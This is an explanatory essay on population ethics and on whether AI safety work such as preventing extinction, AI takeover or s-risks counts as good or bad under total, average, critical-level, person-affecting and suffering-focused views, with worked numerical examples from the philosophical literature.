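# AI safety interventions whose value changes sign across views in population ethics

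## What does it mean for an intervention to change sign between moral views?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice, and so does a government whose climate policy will alter how many people the Earth can support. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. It raises the same questions because some of these catastrophes would end humanity, while others would leave a future full of minds whose lives might be very good or very bad.

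An intervention changes sign between two moral views when, given the same forecasts, its expected value is positive on one and negative on the other. Five kinds of AI safety work affect how many people will live in the future and how their lives go: preventing human extinction, preventing AI systems from taking control, delaying advanced AI, preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, and preventing a single set of values from becoming permanent. The value of each depends partly on what the future will be like and partly on population ethics. On some moral views, almost nothing matters more than humanity's survival. On others survival matters only moderately, and on a few it makes the expected future worse. People who disagree only about how good a project is can argue over its budget, but if they disagree about its sign, each side's spending works against the other's.

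### Welfare, axiology and expected value

Welfare, or well-being, is how good or bad a life is for the person who lives it. Population ethicists usually assign a single number to the welfare of a whole lifetime, with zero marking the boundary between lives that are worth living and lives that are not. Exactly where that boundary lies is contested. Greaves (2017) points out in *Population axiology* that a theory that adds up welfare across people makes no sense without a zero point, while a theory that averages welfare doesn't need one.

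An axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse, and a population axiology ranks outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people there are. Each outcome is an entire history of the world, including everyone who ever lives. An axiology is only one part of a moral theory. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five can still agree that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory needs such a ranking. Philosophers have not agreed on a population axiology, partly because several of them have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, even though each condition looks compelling.

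People choosing an intervention don't know which outcome will follow, so they need a rule for handling risk as well as a ranking of outcomes. The usual rule is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives then counts the same as saving 100 for certain. Some other rules give extra weight to the worst possibilities, but the definition of a sign change used here assumes expected value.

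### Views that differ over whose welfare counts

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) write most of the main candidate views as formulas in N, the number of people who ever live in an outcome, and W, their average lifetime welfare.

| View | Value of an outcome | Effect of adding one person, everyone else unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Total | W × N | Value changes by that person's welfare |
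| Critical-level | (W − c) × N, where c is a fixed welfare level | Value changes by that person's welfare minus c |
| Average | W | Value rises if the person is above the existing average, falls if below |
| Variable-value | W × g(N), or f(W) × g(N) | The effect shrinks as the population grows |
| Presentist | W × N, counting only people alive when the choice is made | None |
| Necessitarian | W × N, counting only people who will exist whatever the choice | None |

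The first few views can rank the same two populations differently. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at welfare 50 with one of 16 people at welfare 25. The totals are 200 and 400, so the larger population is better on the total view. The averages are 50 and 25, so the smaller one is better on the average view. A critical-level view favors the larger population if the critical level is below about 16.7, and the smaller one if it is above that. For example, the scores are 160 and 240 at a critical level of 10, and 120 and 80 at a critical level of 20.

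Defenders of critical-level views generally set c above zero. Adding a life with welfare between zero and c then makes the world worse, even though that life is worth living for the person who has it. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that a bad life also weighs more than an equally good one, in one sense. Adding one life at welfare +10 and one at −10 makes the world worse on any critical-level view with a positive c, but makes no difference to its value on the total view.

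Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. The simpler version ranks populations by W × g(N), where W is average welfare and g rises with the number of people, N, but flattens towards a ceiling. When few people exist, an extra life adds roughly what it would on the total view, and when the population is very large, the ranking comes close to that of the average view. The second version also applies a flattening function, f, to average welfare.

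The last two rows of the table are person-affecting views, which are meant to capture the philosopher Jan Narveson's idea of being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Presentism counts only people who exist now. (Greaves and Ord also mention past people when they describe it, but nothing anyone does now changes past people's welfare, so including them doesn't affect any comparison.) Necessitarianism also counts future people who will exist whichever option is chosen. For example, a child who will be born next year whichever policy a government adopts counts under necessitarianism but not under presentism, while a child who will exist under only one of the policies counts under neither.

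A related idea is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that adding a miserable life makes things worse but adding a happy life does not make things better. The simple presentist formula does not imply this, because it also gives no weight to the misery of people not yet born. The asymmetry is not a complete axiology either. It covers only the addition of one life and leaves much else open, including what "does not make things better" means. It cannot mean that the world with the extra happy person is exactly as good as the world without, for a reason Greaves takes from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose the same extra person could live at welfare 5 or at welfare 100. If each of those worlds were exactly as good as the world without that person, they would be exactly as good as each other, and plainly they are not. Many who accept the asymmetry conclude that the larger world is neither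 better than, worse than, nor equal to the smaller one. For them, some interventions may have no sign, which is different from having a value of zero.

### Views that differ over suffering

Every formula in the table takes a person's lifetime welfare as given. Negative views weigh the happiness and suffering within a life, and give suffering priority. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Ord 2013) sorts these views by strength. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering, so in practice it only breaks ties. The lexical threshold version allows trade-offs until suffering reaches a level that no amount of happiness can outweigh. On the weak version, happiness can in principle outweigh any amount of suffering, but at a constant or varying exchange rate that gives suffering more weight.

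Ord wrote the essay to argue against all four versions, and Knutsson (2016) objects that it makes strong claims with too few caveats and without pointing to published work that disputes them. The classification is useful whether Ord or Knutsson is right, because the four versions can imply different verdicts on the same intervention.

Negative views are easy to confuse with the procreation asymmetry, but the two can disagree about happy lives. Under the asymmetry, adding a long and happy life that includes a month of severe illness is not bad, because the life as a whole is worth living, whereas on the absolute and lexical views it is bad because of that month. Any large civilisation will contain many such months, however well it goes.

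The broader term "suffering-focused" applies to any view that in practice prioritizes making very bad futures less likely, even if someone holds it for reasons that have little to do with the moral weight of suffering.

### Extinction, takeover, s-risk and lock-in

Since humanity will die out eventually, extinction risk means the probability that it does so early, from any cause. *Extinction risk and population ethics* (Greaves 2016) gives the next 100 to 200 years as an example of "early". Existential risk, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is broader because it also covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. People who share no values can still agree on the probability of extinction, but they may disagree about what counts as an existential risk because they may disagree about what is desirable.

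AI takeover means that AI systems with goals people did not intend gain lasting control of the future, whether or not humans die out. Humans might survive a takeover and live under AI control. They might also die out and leave behind a civilisation of digital minds, so human extinction would not necessarily mean that nobody is left to be happy or to suffer. Mogensen reports that some philosophers think such a civilisation could add enormously to the value of the future or subtract enormously from it.

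An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor write of "cosmically significant amounts of suffering" and name space colonisation, by humans or by misaligned AI, as a possible cause. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose, and suffering from natural processes. If "significant" is measured against Earth's past, a galaxy of mostly happy people might count as an s-risk simply because it is so big. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, instead measures significance against the suffering we should expect the future to contain anyway, which restricts the term to futures that go unusually badly.

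Value lock-in occurs when one set of values, good or bad, comes to control the future so firmly that nothing can change it.

### The definition of a sign change

None of these interventions creates a future outright. Each one makes some futures more likely and others less likely, and its value on a given moral view is

value of the intervention = sum over all futures of (change in that future's probability) × (that future's value on the view).

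The changes in probability always add up to zero, since any probability one future gains must be lost by others. Adding the same number to every value a view assigns therefore leaves the sign of every intervention unchanged, and so does doubling every value. We can check whether an intervention changes sign between the total view and the average view by calculating its value under each. A common unit is necessary only for comparing sizes. Greaves and Ord observe that the average view's scores of 50 and 25 in the case above could as well be 50 million and 25 million, so any method that averages the views by one's credence in them must first set a common scale.

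The lexical views need a small adjustment because they don't represent the value of a future as a single number. Their adherents can calculate the sum for suffering first, and for happiness only if the first sum is zero.

Much of the apparent conflict between the views is only about how important an intervention is. Greaves contrasts a "dismissive" attitude to extinction with a "serious" one. On the dismissive attitude, extinction is bad only because of the pain and suffering it involves. On the serious attitude, it is also bad because it prevents all the good lives that would have followed. Greaves illustrates the size of that loss with a figure of 100,000 times the value of making every life 10% better for a century. Preventing extinction is good on both attitudes, and the two can even agree about priorities. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice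 between saving 100 million people from malaria and removing a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone alive. With about seven billion people in the world, the second option saves 700 million present lives in expectation, so even someone who gives future generations no weight should choose it.

If an intervention requires a sacrifice, it can have positive value on one moral view and negative value on another that gives its benefits less weight. Greaves and Ord suppose that the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to cut the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. For a presentist, the sacrifice outweighs the benefit. Even if extinction destroyed all of every present person's welfare, the reduction in risk would be worth only a hundredth of the welfare given up. For someone on the total view who expects humanity to last another million years,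 with seven billion people in each century, the reduction is worth about a hundred times the sacrifice. Both can agree that extinction is bad and on how likely it is. An intervention with no value on a view becomes negative if it uses up something that has value on that view.

### A worked example with three futures

Other sign changes would remain even if the intervention cost nothing. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how. One unit of happiness is the amount that exactly cancels one unit of suffering within a single person's life, so the total view gives the two equal weight.

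- Future A is early extinction, with 0 units of happiness and 0 of suffering.
- Future B is large and good, with 990 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.
- Future C is large and bad, with 10 units of happiness and 200 of suffering.

The zeros in A are a simplification. They leave out the deaths themselves, and also the animals that would outlive humanity.

Suppose that a project makes extinction one percentage point less likely, and that if humanity survives it has an 80% chance of ending up in B and a 20% chance of ending up in C. The project then moves 0.8 percentage points of probability from A to B and 0.2 from A to C. Counting in hundredths of a unit, expected happiness rises by 0.8 × 990 + 0.2 × 10 = 794, and expected suffering rises by 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48. On the total view the project is worth 794 − 48 = 746. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the project is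 worth 794 − 48w, which reaches zero when w is about 16.5. On the same forecast, then, the project is good under a weak negative view with an exchange rate of 10 and bad under one with a rate of 20.

The table sets this beside three other ways of moving a single point of probability.

| Move | Happiness | Suffering | Total view | If suffering counts w times as much | Absolute negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
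| From A, 80% to B and 20% to C | +794 | +48 | +746 | Good if w is below about 16.5 | Bad |
| From C to B | +980 | −190 | +1,170 | Good at every w | Good |
| From B to A | −990 | −10 | −980 | Good only if w is above 99 | Good |
| From C to A | −10 | −200 | +190 | Good if w is above 0.05 | Good |

Moving probability from C to B adds happiness and removes suffering, so it is good at any exchange rate between the two. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues more generally that virtually all views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable, all else equal, while pure extinction-risk reduction can look like buying more tickets in a lottery that has some terrible outcomes. The last row shows a less familiar result, which is that extinction is better than C on the total view too. On that view, preventing extinction is good only because B is likely to follow.

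The verdict of the lexical threshold view depends on where the threshold is set. If it is 100 units, happiness can outweigh the suffering in B but never the suffering in C. The extinction project raises the probability of C by a fifth of a percentage point, and if the ban on trade-offs also covers risks of such suffering, no probability of B can make up for that increase. If the threshold is 500 units, none of the suffering in the example reaches it, so happiness can outweigh all of it.

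Real projects usually make more than one of these moves. Suppose each point taken from extinction also comes with some shift from C to B, perhaps because the same work makes the surviving civilisation wiser. Each point moved from C to B removes 190 units of suffering, so a shift of just over a quarter of a point cancels the 48 units that survival adds. With any larger shift, the project is good however much weight suffering gets, even on the absolute negative view. The sign of work to prevent extinction therefore depends heavily on what else the work does.

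The total and negative views require only the totals of happiness and suffering. The average and variable-value views also require population sizes because they are non-additive, which Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use to mean that the value of a world is not a sum of separate contributions from each individual. Future B has a net welfare of 980, which might be 98 people at welfare 10 or 980 people at welfare 1. Suppose that 100 people have lived so far, with average welfare 5. The first version of B raises the average of all history to about 7.5, and the second lowers it to about 1.4. Moving probability from A to B is therefore good on the average view in the first case and bad in the second. A critical level of 2 produces the same split, with scores of +784 and −980, even though critical-level views are additive. For a presentist, neither version of B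 has any value unless somebody now alive shares in it.

### Disagreement about value and disagreement about the future

The 80% probability that survival leads to B is a forecast, and people can disagree about it as widely as they disagree about ethics. At 80%, the break-even weight on suffering is 16.5. It rises to 48 if the probability is 95%, and falls to about 4.8 at 50% and 1.3 at 20%. Below roughly 16%, the break-even weight is less than 1, so the extinction project is bad even on the total view.

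The 80% describes whatever replaces extinction, so how it comes about is a separate question. Mogensen suggests imagining that the cause of extinction is removed as completely as possible, rather than that the world barely survives it. A civilisation that avoided a war may well have better prospects than one that barely survived it. A project that turns extinction into near-extinction should therefore be judged by the forecast for a civilisation that barely survived.

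Two people might both oppose the project for different reasons. One gives suffering and happiness equal weight but thinks survival has only a 10% chance of going well. The other accepts the 80% figure but counts suffering twenty times as much as happiness. Evidence that the chance of a good future is 80% would change only the first person's mind. To persuade the second, someone would have to argue against giving suffering extra weight. Ord calls the first kind of position "practically-negative" utilitarianism. Its holders value happiness and suffering symmetrically but believe that suffering outweighs happiness in most lives or, in a milder form, that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to help.

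David Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* defines a ratio for each kind of disagreement. A person's N-ratio, for "normative", is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Their E-ratio, for "expected", is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. The further the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for reducing extinction risk; when the N-ratio is higher, improving the quality of the future looks better. Althaus presents this as a guide to priorities, but in the three-future example it also gives the sign. Survival there brings 794 units of happiness for every 48 of suffering, an E-ratio of about 16.5 to 1, so it is good on views with a lower N-ratio and bad on views with a higher one.

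N-ratios are hard to measure. Althaus proposes thought experiments, such as asking how large a utopia of kind, intelligent and compassionate people must be to be worth creating if it also contains 100 people in extreme suffering. The answers would probably depend on the wording and the kind of suffering. Someone might require many years of flourishing to outweigh a minute of torture but only an hour to outweigh a week of depression, in which case no single weight describes that person's values. Choosing units is also difficult. Ord doubts that there is any natural scale for saying that suffering matters "more" than happiness, except how much each contributes to a person's own welfare. The example uses that scale, and the figure of 16.5 would be meaningless without some such convention.

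The two ratios also don't completely separate values from forecasts. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, may see immense value in computer programs that feel bliss, while on many other views such programs have no positive value. Two people could therefore agree on how many of these programs the future will contain and still report very different E-ratios. The definition of a sign change requires a shared forecast in the sense that both people agree on what will happen (how many beings there will be, of what kinds, and with what experiences) before either judges any of it good or bad.

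## Is preventing human extinction good on the total view?

On the total view, each extra life changes the value of the world by its own welfare, so the usual case for preventing extinction starts with the number of lives the future could hold. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years.

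Later writers estimated how much is at stake. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom imagined humanity colonising the Virgo supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) gives the resulting population as about 10³⁸. Nick Beckstead (2013) expected civilisation to last ten billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 years in expectation. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) calculated that cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and ten quadrillion if 10²⁴ are.

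All these calculations fit one formula:

value of cutting the risk = reduction in risk × (number of future lives × their average welfare − value of what happens without humanity).

The number of possible future lives makes the value of preventing extinction large, but whether that value is positive or negative depends on average welfare. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that the best-known calculations combine a claim about size with a claim about sign, and often leave the second unstated. Greaves and MacAskill do state it, assuming that people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. Beckstead thought so too, but called it an open question. Parfit later wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" falls well short of "will". If average welfare is negative, preventing extinction is extremely bad because so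 many lives would follow.

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a detailed attempt to establish whether preventing extinction is good or bad in expectation, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume the total view for most of the argument. They also assume that nearly all future beings, in expectation, live in scenarios where humanity's descendants colonise space. They therefore ask whether colonisation would be good, and whether it would be better than what would happen otherwise.

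### Extrapolating from present welfare

The simplest forecast is that the future resembles the present on a larger scale. Most people report more positive than negative emotions, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that human welfare is probably positive. They warn, however, that people can call a life worth living even if it contains more suffering than happiness. Animals make the total much harder to estimate. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 vertebrates of all kinds, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, mostly in conditions that probably make their lives bad. Many small wild species produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young and painfully.

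These ratios may not last. Cheaper meat substitutes could end factory farming, although meat consumption per person has risen for over fifty years. Wild animal populations have also been shrinking. The result also depends on how much an insect's welfare counts relative to a human's. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, colonisation has positive expected value if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, and negative expected value if it is weighted by the square root of that number.

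A rough example shows why the sign flips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's has about one million. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, 10,000 bees count for about an eighth of a human. If it is proportional to the square root of neuron count, they count for about 34 humans. Suppose each bee's life is, before weighting, as bad as the human's is good. The total is then positive under the first rule and negative under the second. Nobody has a settled argument for either rule, and the model's sign also depends on guesses about insect welfare and about whether humanity will ever improve the lives of wild animals.

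If humanity never leaves Earth, its main effect on animals may be to reduce their numbers by destroying habitats. Mogensen cites average declines of 28% among land vertebrates and 22% among marine vertebrates over about forty years. On the total view, this effect counts in favor of human survival if most wild animals have bad lives, but against it if their lives are slightly good. A few billion flourishing humans may then be displacing a far greater number of animals whose small amounts of welfare add up to more than the humans' welfare. The comparison resembles Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the implication of the total view that any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living.

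Mogensen discusses a version of the total view that avoids this. Each life's welfare is represented by two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and one for lower goods such as bodily pleasure. The population with the greater total of higher goods is better, and the total of lower goods matters only to break ties. A population is therefore better than any number of contented animals whose total of higher goods is smaller.

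The same rule could answer the objection from factory farming, if the harm to the animals counts only on the lower scale. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. Many observers think these birds have wretched lives, but the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk disagree, noting that the birds have ample food and that only 5% die before slaughter. If the lives are just slightly bad, it may seem reasonable that no number of them could outweigh the best human lives. This is much less reasonable if the birds are in agony, because a little more art or science would then justify any amount of agony.

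### What future agents will want

A spacefaring civilisation would probably differ too much from ours for present ratios to be a good guide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore compare the preferences that powerful future agents would have about others with the ones we would have after ideal reflection. The two could agree, be unrelated, or be exactly opposed. Exact opposition seems unlikely because there are so many other things to want. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would have no particular wish to prevent happiness. If future agents can get what they want, more of their deliberate effort should go into things we would value than into things we would hate.

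The largest uncertainty concerns beings without power, which might greatly outnumber the agents in charge. They could include digital minds (conscious software that does work or populates simulations) and animals spread to other planets. If the agents are indifferent to them, their welfare will be a side effect of the tasks they do. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, since one injury can harm an animal far more than one meal can help it, but designed minds need not have that imbalance. Some agents might also create minds purely to be blissful or in agony. Such minds would experience far more happiness or suffering per unit of energy than working minds, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect many more agents to choose bliss.

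Their conclusion does not require most futures to be good. Suppose 10% of futures are run by altruists and worth +100, and the other 90% are run by indifferent agents and worth −5. The expected value is 10 − 4.5 = +5.5. If the indifferent futures are worth −12 instead, the expected value falls to −0.8. Most of the serious objections to this step concern how bad the indifferent futures would be.

Anthis argues that preventing human extinction could be very bad. Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals are arguably the two greatest sources of suffering today, and neither requires anyone to want animals to suffer. The historical progress that optimists cite has mostly helped humans, while future beings may be small, strange and politically powerless. A forecaster in 1900 who correctly predicted the spread of human rights could easily have missed the growth of factory farming. Brauner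 and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided with little loss of productivity. That is plausible, but people tolerate factory farming for fairly modest savings. The reply is much weaker if suffering improves digital workers' performance.

Another objection is that good things may be harder to create than bad ones. If a good life needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and pleasure together, a future that lacks one of them might contain little of value, whereas pain is bad on its own. Anthis lists this among the reasons for pessimism, and it doesn't depend on giving suffering extra moral weight. It gives little reason for pessimism to hedonists who think bliss is as simple as agony. Someone who thinks value is complex can still expect a positive total, but only if the rare futures that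 contain all these goods are good enough to make up for the many that don't.

Anthis also mentions that an agent might threaten to create suffering minds to extort resources from a rival who cares about them. Agents could protect themselves by committing in advance never to give in, and a threat that works need not be carried out. Both points reduce the expected harm, but it could still be large.

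Anthis scored about twenty considerations and combined the scores in several ways. About 30% of these methods gave a highly negative total, 40% a weakly negative one and 30% a weakly positive one. This doesn't imply a 70% probability that the future will be bad. The scores measure how strongly each argument points up or down, and many of the arguments overlap. They also don't directly measure how much happiness the best futures would contain, which the optimistic case depends on. Anthis draws the moderate conclusion that the future's expected value is not highly positive, and that altruists should move resources from securing a large future population to improving its quality.

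Other critics reject the equal weighting of happiness and suffering, which is a disagreement with the total view itself.

### What would replace humanity

So far the comparison has been with an empty universe. However, most causes of human extinction would leave other animals alive. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic, which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates to make up a fifth of this century's existential risk, would be unlikely to kill distantly related species. Wild animals would then go on living, for better or worse, and in the hundreds of millions of years that remain some of their descendants might build a civilisation. Extraterrestrials might also settle space that humans would otherwise have used. On the total view their welfare counts as much as ours, so human extinction costs only the difference between the two futures. (A misaligned AI that killed everyone could colonise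 space too, but the value of a future run by AI needs separate treatment.)

Brauner and Grosse-Holz model this with three numbers. The first, p, is the chance that another civilisation colonises space if humanity dies out, reduced to allow for a late start. The second, a, is the value and disvalue that civilisation creates, added together, as a fraction of the human amount. The third, r, is its ratio of value to disvalue divided by the human ratio. They assume that r is at most 1, so the replacement is no better than humanity by our standards. The table uses invented figures of p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and r = 0.5.

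| Value and disvalue if humanity colonises | Net value | Expected value of the replacement | Value of survival compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | +80 | +25.5 | +54.5 |
| 60 and 40 | +20 | −5.7 | +25.7 |
| 40 and 60 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 and 80 | −60 | −31.1 | −28.9 |

Taking the replacement into account should lead a strong optimist to value survival less, because some of the good would have happened anyway, and a mild optimist to value it more. Every pessimist should find survival less bad, and in the third row the objection to it disappears. For a pessimist, preventing extinction is good only if the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as human colonisation, which means more than twice as bad at p = 0.5 and more than ten times as bad at p = 0.1.

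That is a demanding condition if other civilisations are rare or would arrive late. The assumption about r is also questionable. It relies on the idea that our ideals, even after long reflection, would depend on human culture or brain structure. Several readers of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's draft said theirs would not. Humans have extended moral concern beyond the tribe, but have also built factory farms and committed genocide. We have no other technological species to compare ourselves with, so we can't say whether that record is better or worse than average. If alien civilisations exist, human survival also brings a risk, since we might fight one or destroy one that would have been happier than ours.

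Survivors could also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call wild guesses that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to relieving their suffering. They also guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. Relief would then use about 5% of the resources, and deliberate harm about 2.5%. On these figures survival reduces suffering overall, so it looks good even to someone who gives happiness no weight. The result reverses if agents devote less than about 20 times as much to altruistic aims as to opposite ones. Well-meaning agents might also count spreading life as altruism even if it brought more suffering.

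Efforts to reduce extinction risk from pandemics or nuclear war also prevent catastrophes that humanity would survive, but with worse values or a reckless arms race. In their essay on reducing extinction risk, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put this benefit at about half the long-term impact of avoiding extinction. They add a smaller benefit from keeping options open, worth 0.07 on a scale where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Such side effects can change a project's sign, but they are a weaker reason to choose extinction work over projects that promote peace and cooperation directly. The first benefit also mostly doesn't apply to misaligned AI, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz think is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a recoverable disaster.

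### Estimates from 2025

More recent work tries to separate the chance of surviving from the value of what follows. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) gives illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival this century and a future that achieves 10% of the best feasible value. The *Supplement* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, multiplies two such numbers to approximate the future's expected value. In the *Supplement*, "surviving" means avoiding any near-total loss of value, not only extinction.

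On MacAskill's figures, we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which we survive is worth 10% of the best feasible outcome, so the expected value of the future is 8% of that outcome. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. That is a reason to work on improving the future, but survival still matters because even a tenth of the best outcome would be astronomically valuable. The model also takes it as an input that surviving futures have positive value, so it can't settle whether survival is good.

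Kruus asks how likely a net-positive future must be for the future's expected value to reach the equivalent of 10¹⁴ good lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's figures. If the future population would be 10²⁴, the probability need only be 50.00000001%. For 10¹⁸ people it must be 50.01%, and for 10¹⁴ people a good outcome must be practically certain. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the expected value is zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the present lives it saves.

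Although these thresholds look easy to meet, a small error in the probability could reverse the conclusion. With 10¹⁸ people, a probability of 49.99% would make survival as bad in expectation as 50.01% makes it good, and no forecast of the distant future is accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point. Kruus's model also assumes that good and bad futures are equal in magnitude, so it leaves out the possibility, on which Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely, that the best futures are much better than the worst likely ones are bad. Whether that possibility is realistic matters far more than small differences in probability.

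### When most lives fall below a critical level

On a critical-level view, a future can be bad even if every life in it is worth living. Assuming nothing would replace humanity, survival has positive value only if the average welfare of the lives it adds exceeds the critical level, c. Mogensen illustrates this with a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, in which emulated minds do most of the work in the economy. These minds are made by scanning human brains and running them on computers. They would often make temporary copies of themselves, called spurs, which last minutes or hours and end after finishing a task. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the emulated minds' work.

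Suppose that each happy year adds one unit of welfare and that c is 10. Someone who lives for 80 happy years adds 80 units on the total view and 70 on the critical-level view. A spur that is happy for one hour adds about 0.0001 units on the total view but subtracts almost 10 on the critical-level view, where eight such spurs outweigh the 80-year life. A million happy hours add about 114 units on the total view, however they are divided into lives. On the critical-level view, they add about 100 units if they belong to people who live for 80 years, but subtract about 10 million if each hour belongs to a separate spur.

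A defender of critical levels could reply that a spur is an episode in the life of the mind it came from rather than a new person, so no extra deduction applies. Mogensen acknowledges that personal identity becomes unclear in such cases, but thinks it plausible that spurs are individuals whose lifetime welfare falls below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Whether a future is good or bad overall could therefore depend on how we count people, even if we agree on how many happy hours it contains.

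Animals raise the same problem today. Most wild animals probably fall below the critical level even if their lives are good, so on this view each of them makes the world worse, and humanity's destruction of habitats counts in humanity's favor. Some defenders of critical levels prefer a lower level for species whose members have little sense of their own past and future, and a level of zero for creatures that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since for any population of flourishing humans, a large enough population of ants with lives barely worth living would be better.

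## Is preventing human extinction good on the average view?

Critical-level views compare each new life with a fixed welfare level, whereas the average view compares it with the average welfare of everyone else. On the average view, survival is good if the people it adds would be better off, on average, than all those who will have lived if humanity dies out soon. Suppose that 1,000 people have lived, with average welfare 2. Adding 100 people at welfare 6 raises the average to about 2.36, while adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers it to about 1.91, even though their lives are worth living.

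Greaves and Ord write that humanity's continuation and expansion matter little on the average view, at least compared with the total view. They also point out that living standards have risen over the centuries. Even if progress stopped now, further generations at today's level would raise the average across all of history. This is a reason to favor survival on the average view, but it assumes that only humans count. The average that future lives must exceed may be much lower if it includes animals, and it could be almost anywhere if there are civilisations on other planets.

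### How the average view comes to resemble a critical-level view

Suppose that N individuals exist whatever we do, with average welfare a, and that survival adds n more, with average welfare w. Then

change in the average = n × (w − a) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/N. In the example with 100 people at welfare 6, the exact change is 0.36 and the approximation gives 0.4. With a million background lives instead of 1,000, the two differ by 0.01%. A large background population shrinks every option's effect on the average by nearly the same factor, so the ranking of options depends on n(w − a), which is the score under a critical-level view with a critical level of a.

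Tarsney and Thomas prove that this agreement is general. They define the background population as the number of individuals at each welfare level who will exist whichever option we choose. It doesn't matter whether they are the same individuals. If the background is large enough, the average view ranks any two options as the critical-level view does, and the two views also nearly agree about how much better one improvement is than another. If the critical-level view prefers option X to option Y, the background is large enough when

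N > (x × V(Y) − y × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)),

where x and y are the numbers of people the options add, and V is an option's critical-level score.

For example, suppose we can add either 1,000 people at welfare 3 or ten people at welfare 50 to a background population with average welfare 2. With the critical level set at 2, the options score 1,000 and 480. On the average view, adding the thousand is better only if the background population exceeds about 904. With 500 background lives, adding the ten is better because it raises the average to 2.94, while adding the thousand raises it to 2.67. With 1,000 background lives, adding the thousand is better.

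The threshold depends on the options, so the same background may be huge relative to one choice and tiny relative to another. But if survival affects nobody else, its value has the same sign as w − a, no matter how small the background is. The size of the background matters when survival requires a sacrifice, for example by people alive today.

### What past animals imply about catastrophe

Fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today, and about 10¹¹ have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of past animals by assuming that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth die each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Both figures are deliberately low, because most wild animals die well before the age of ten. If humanity keeps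 its present numbers on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁷ future people. A spacefaring civilisation of digital minds could be vastly larger than any of these populations.

Tarsney and Thomas then ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe less likely. They define such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the future population, whether or not everyone dies. In their example, 10¹⁰ present people have welfare 1, 10¹⁷ possible future people have welfare 2, the background population has average welfare 0, and the probability of catastrophe is 50%. The table converts their results into the share of lifetime welfare each present person should give up to reduce that probability by one in 100 million.

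| View | Background lives | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 20% |
| Critical-level, with the level at 0 | Any number | 20% |

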